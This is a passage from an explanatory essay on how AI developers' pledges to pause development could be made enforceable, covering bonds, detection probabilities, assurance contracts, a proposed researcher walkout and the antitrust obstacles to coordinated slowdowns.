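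A bond adds to the loss that a cheat can expect. Marlow's $5 million loss in cancelled orders was too small to deter a secret crop worth $6 million. With a bond of B million dollars and a 90 per cent chance of detection, the company would comply if:

0.9 × (5 + B) > 6

The bond therefore has to exceed about $1.7 million. If observers also raise a false alarm against an honest company 5 per cent of the time, and a false alarm costs Marlow the bond too, the figure rises to about $2.1 million. If they catch only half of all secret crops, it rises to $8.3 million, so better verification reduces the bond needed to guarantee a pledge.

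An AI company would need a much larger bond. If resuming early were worth $10 billion and outsiders had an 80 per cent chance of noticing, the bond alone would have to exceed $12.5 billion to deter a breach. That is a large sum even for OpenAI, which Basu says was trying to raise at least $30 billion. A forfeited bond should go to someone who has no say in deciding whether a breach occurred, since a rival that stood to collect $12.5 billion would have a reason to allege breaches that hadn't happened. The contract would also need careful drafting, because American courts often refuse to enforce a term that only punishes.

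Alternatively, the company could let an outside body block it from resuming development, as the FDA can with a drug trial on clinical hold. For example, a cloud provider could agree to refuse any training job above a certain size until an independent assessor approved it. This prevents a breach instead of punishing it afterwards. The arrangement fails if the company has other chips or can replace the assessor.

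OpenAI accepted a weaker version when it restructured in October 2025. It agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that a safety committee of its non-profit parent could halt the release of a model. The committee is part of OpenAI's own structure and its stated power is over releases, so it is of little use for stopping a training run. But the two attorneys general can go to court to enforce the promise, which is true of few other AI safety promises.

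### Signing only if others sign

Unlike a bond, an assurance contract helps a company that fears pausing alone, because it binds nobody until enough parties have signed. Crowdfunding works this way, since backers pay only if the project reaches its target.

Suppose five companies grow Marlow's strain along the same river, and the river stays safe if at least four of them stop. A safe river is worth $3 million a year to each company, and stopping costs each one $2 million a year. A company that stops alone loses $2 million, and the river is still in danger. Under a contract that takes effect only when all five have signed, each company gains $1 million if the contract takes effect and loses nothing if it doesn't, so a company is never worse off for signing.

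Requiring everyone's signature gives each company a veto. If each has an independent 90 per cent chance of signing, all five will sign only 59 per cent of the time. If four signatures were enough, the contract would take effect 92 per cent of the time. But a company that expected the other four to sign would prefer to stay out, because it would get the safe river without being bound by the contract. If two or more companies reasoned that way, the contract would fail.

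The five-signature contract still leaves each company tempted to cheat. Once all five had stopped, any one could secretly resume and save $2 million while the other four kept the river safe. With a 90 per cent chance of detection, each company would also need to post a bond of more than $2.2 million to deter this. An assurance contract is enough by itself only in an assurance game, where no party wants to break a joint pause.

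### A walkout by researchers

*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes such a pledge for the people who build AI models. Each researcher would promise to stop work on advancing AI for at least K months if at least N employees at every frontier laboratory signed too. The proposal leaves N and K open and suggests seven laboratories, including Alibaba and DeepSeek in China. A website would verify each signer's employer and publish a running count of signers at each laboratory, without naming the laboratory. It would reveal the signers' names only if the pledge took effect.

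Confidentiality protects early signers, but the pledge would be hard to trigger. If each of the seven laboratories had an independent 80 per cent chance of reaching N, the chance of all seven reaching it would be only 21 per cent. If the pledge were triggered, the publication of their names would be the only thing compelling signers to leave.

Researchers would also give up months of pay unless they used holiday or switched to safety work, and their employers might dismiss them. According to the proposal, many researchers at American companies are foreign citizens, and someone on an H-1B work visa has 60 days to find a new sponsor after losing a job. Chinese researchers might face worse than dismissal. American labour law protects workers who strike together over pay or conditions, but it may not cover a walkout over what their company builds.

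Employees would find a pause much easier if their company ordered it and kept paying them. In its early scaling policy, Anthropic promised to manage its finances so that it could support a pause. Even then, staff who own shares would lose money if a competitor pulled ahead, so a company that expects them to report breaches should probably compensate them for observing the pause.

### When slowing down together is illegal

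An assurance contract between AI companies would be an agreement among competitors to produce less, which is close to what antitrust law exists to prevent. In the United States, the Justice Department can prosecute such agreements as crimes, and overcharged customers can sue for three times their loss.

Good intentions are a weak defence under competition law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' society that had banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that cheap bids led to unsafe buildings, but the Court replied that competition law does not allow the argument that competition itself is dangerous. Companies that agreed to slow AI development because racing is unsafe would be making much the same argument.

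The courts have some reason to be suspicious of agreements to slow a technology down. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to delay equipment that reduced pollution, and they settled by promising not to do so. Their agreement had left the public breathing dirtier air. An agreement to delay a dangerous product can look the same from outside as one to delay a costly improvement.

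The antitrust risk depends on what the companies agree to. Shared safety tests resemble ordinary industry standards, which courts usually judge by weighing their benefits against the harm to competition. A cap on training or a common release date carries much more risk. A company may stop on its own, but if it and its rivals each announce that they will stop once the others do, a court could treat the exchange as an agreement. Calls for a slowdown in 2026 have already helped trigger one antitrust lawsuit.

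Companies can ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a plan. A favourable answer wouldn't stop customers or state governments from suing, so Congress would have to pass a narrow exemption to remove the risk. The exemption could cover only halts with a published safety condition and an independent judge, which would make it harder to use as cover for a cartel. Congress could also impose the same limit on everyone, so that companies need no agreement.

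### Does enforcement discourage pledges?

A company that can be punished for breaking a promise may decide not to make one, or may write it so loosely that nobody could prove a breach. States have worried about this too. A report by the International Law Commission records the view that states should be able to make statements without feeling "constrained by the possibility of having to accept legal commitments".

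The AI companies' record gives this objection some support. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally in February 2026, the month after SB 53 made companies' frameworks enforceable, and OpenAI keeps its firmest promise outside its legal document. But Anthropic blamed competition, which is enough to explain its decision, and Google had already softened its wording before California's governor signed the law. The 1974 judgment did not stop states from making unilateral pledges. Several nuclear powers have since announced moratoria on testing and on making bomb material, although they may not have worried much about a court that could rarely hear a case against them.

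Losing some pledges may also be acceptable. Suppose ten companies would pledge to pause if nobody could enforce the pledge, but only two would keep it when pausing became expensive. If enforcement deterred six of the ten and the other four all paused, there would be fewer pledges but twice as many pauses. The refusals would also show which companies were willing to pledge only if nobody could hold them to it.

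Vague pledges are worse than no pledges because the public may mistake them for real commitments. A law could reduce this problem by requiring every large developer to publish a trigger, a scope and a release condition for a halt, so that a company couldn't avoid liability by saying less than its rivals. The law could also let a company end a halt after giving public notice, but punish it heavily for secretly resuming or for lying about having stopped. A company could accept those terms without risking its future on a forecast, and its rivals would have the notice period to respond.
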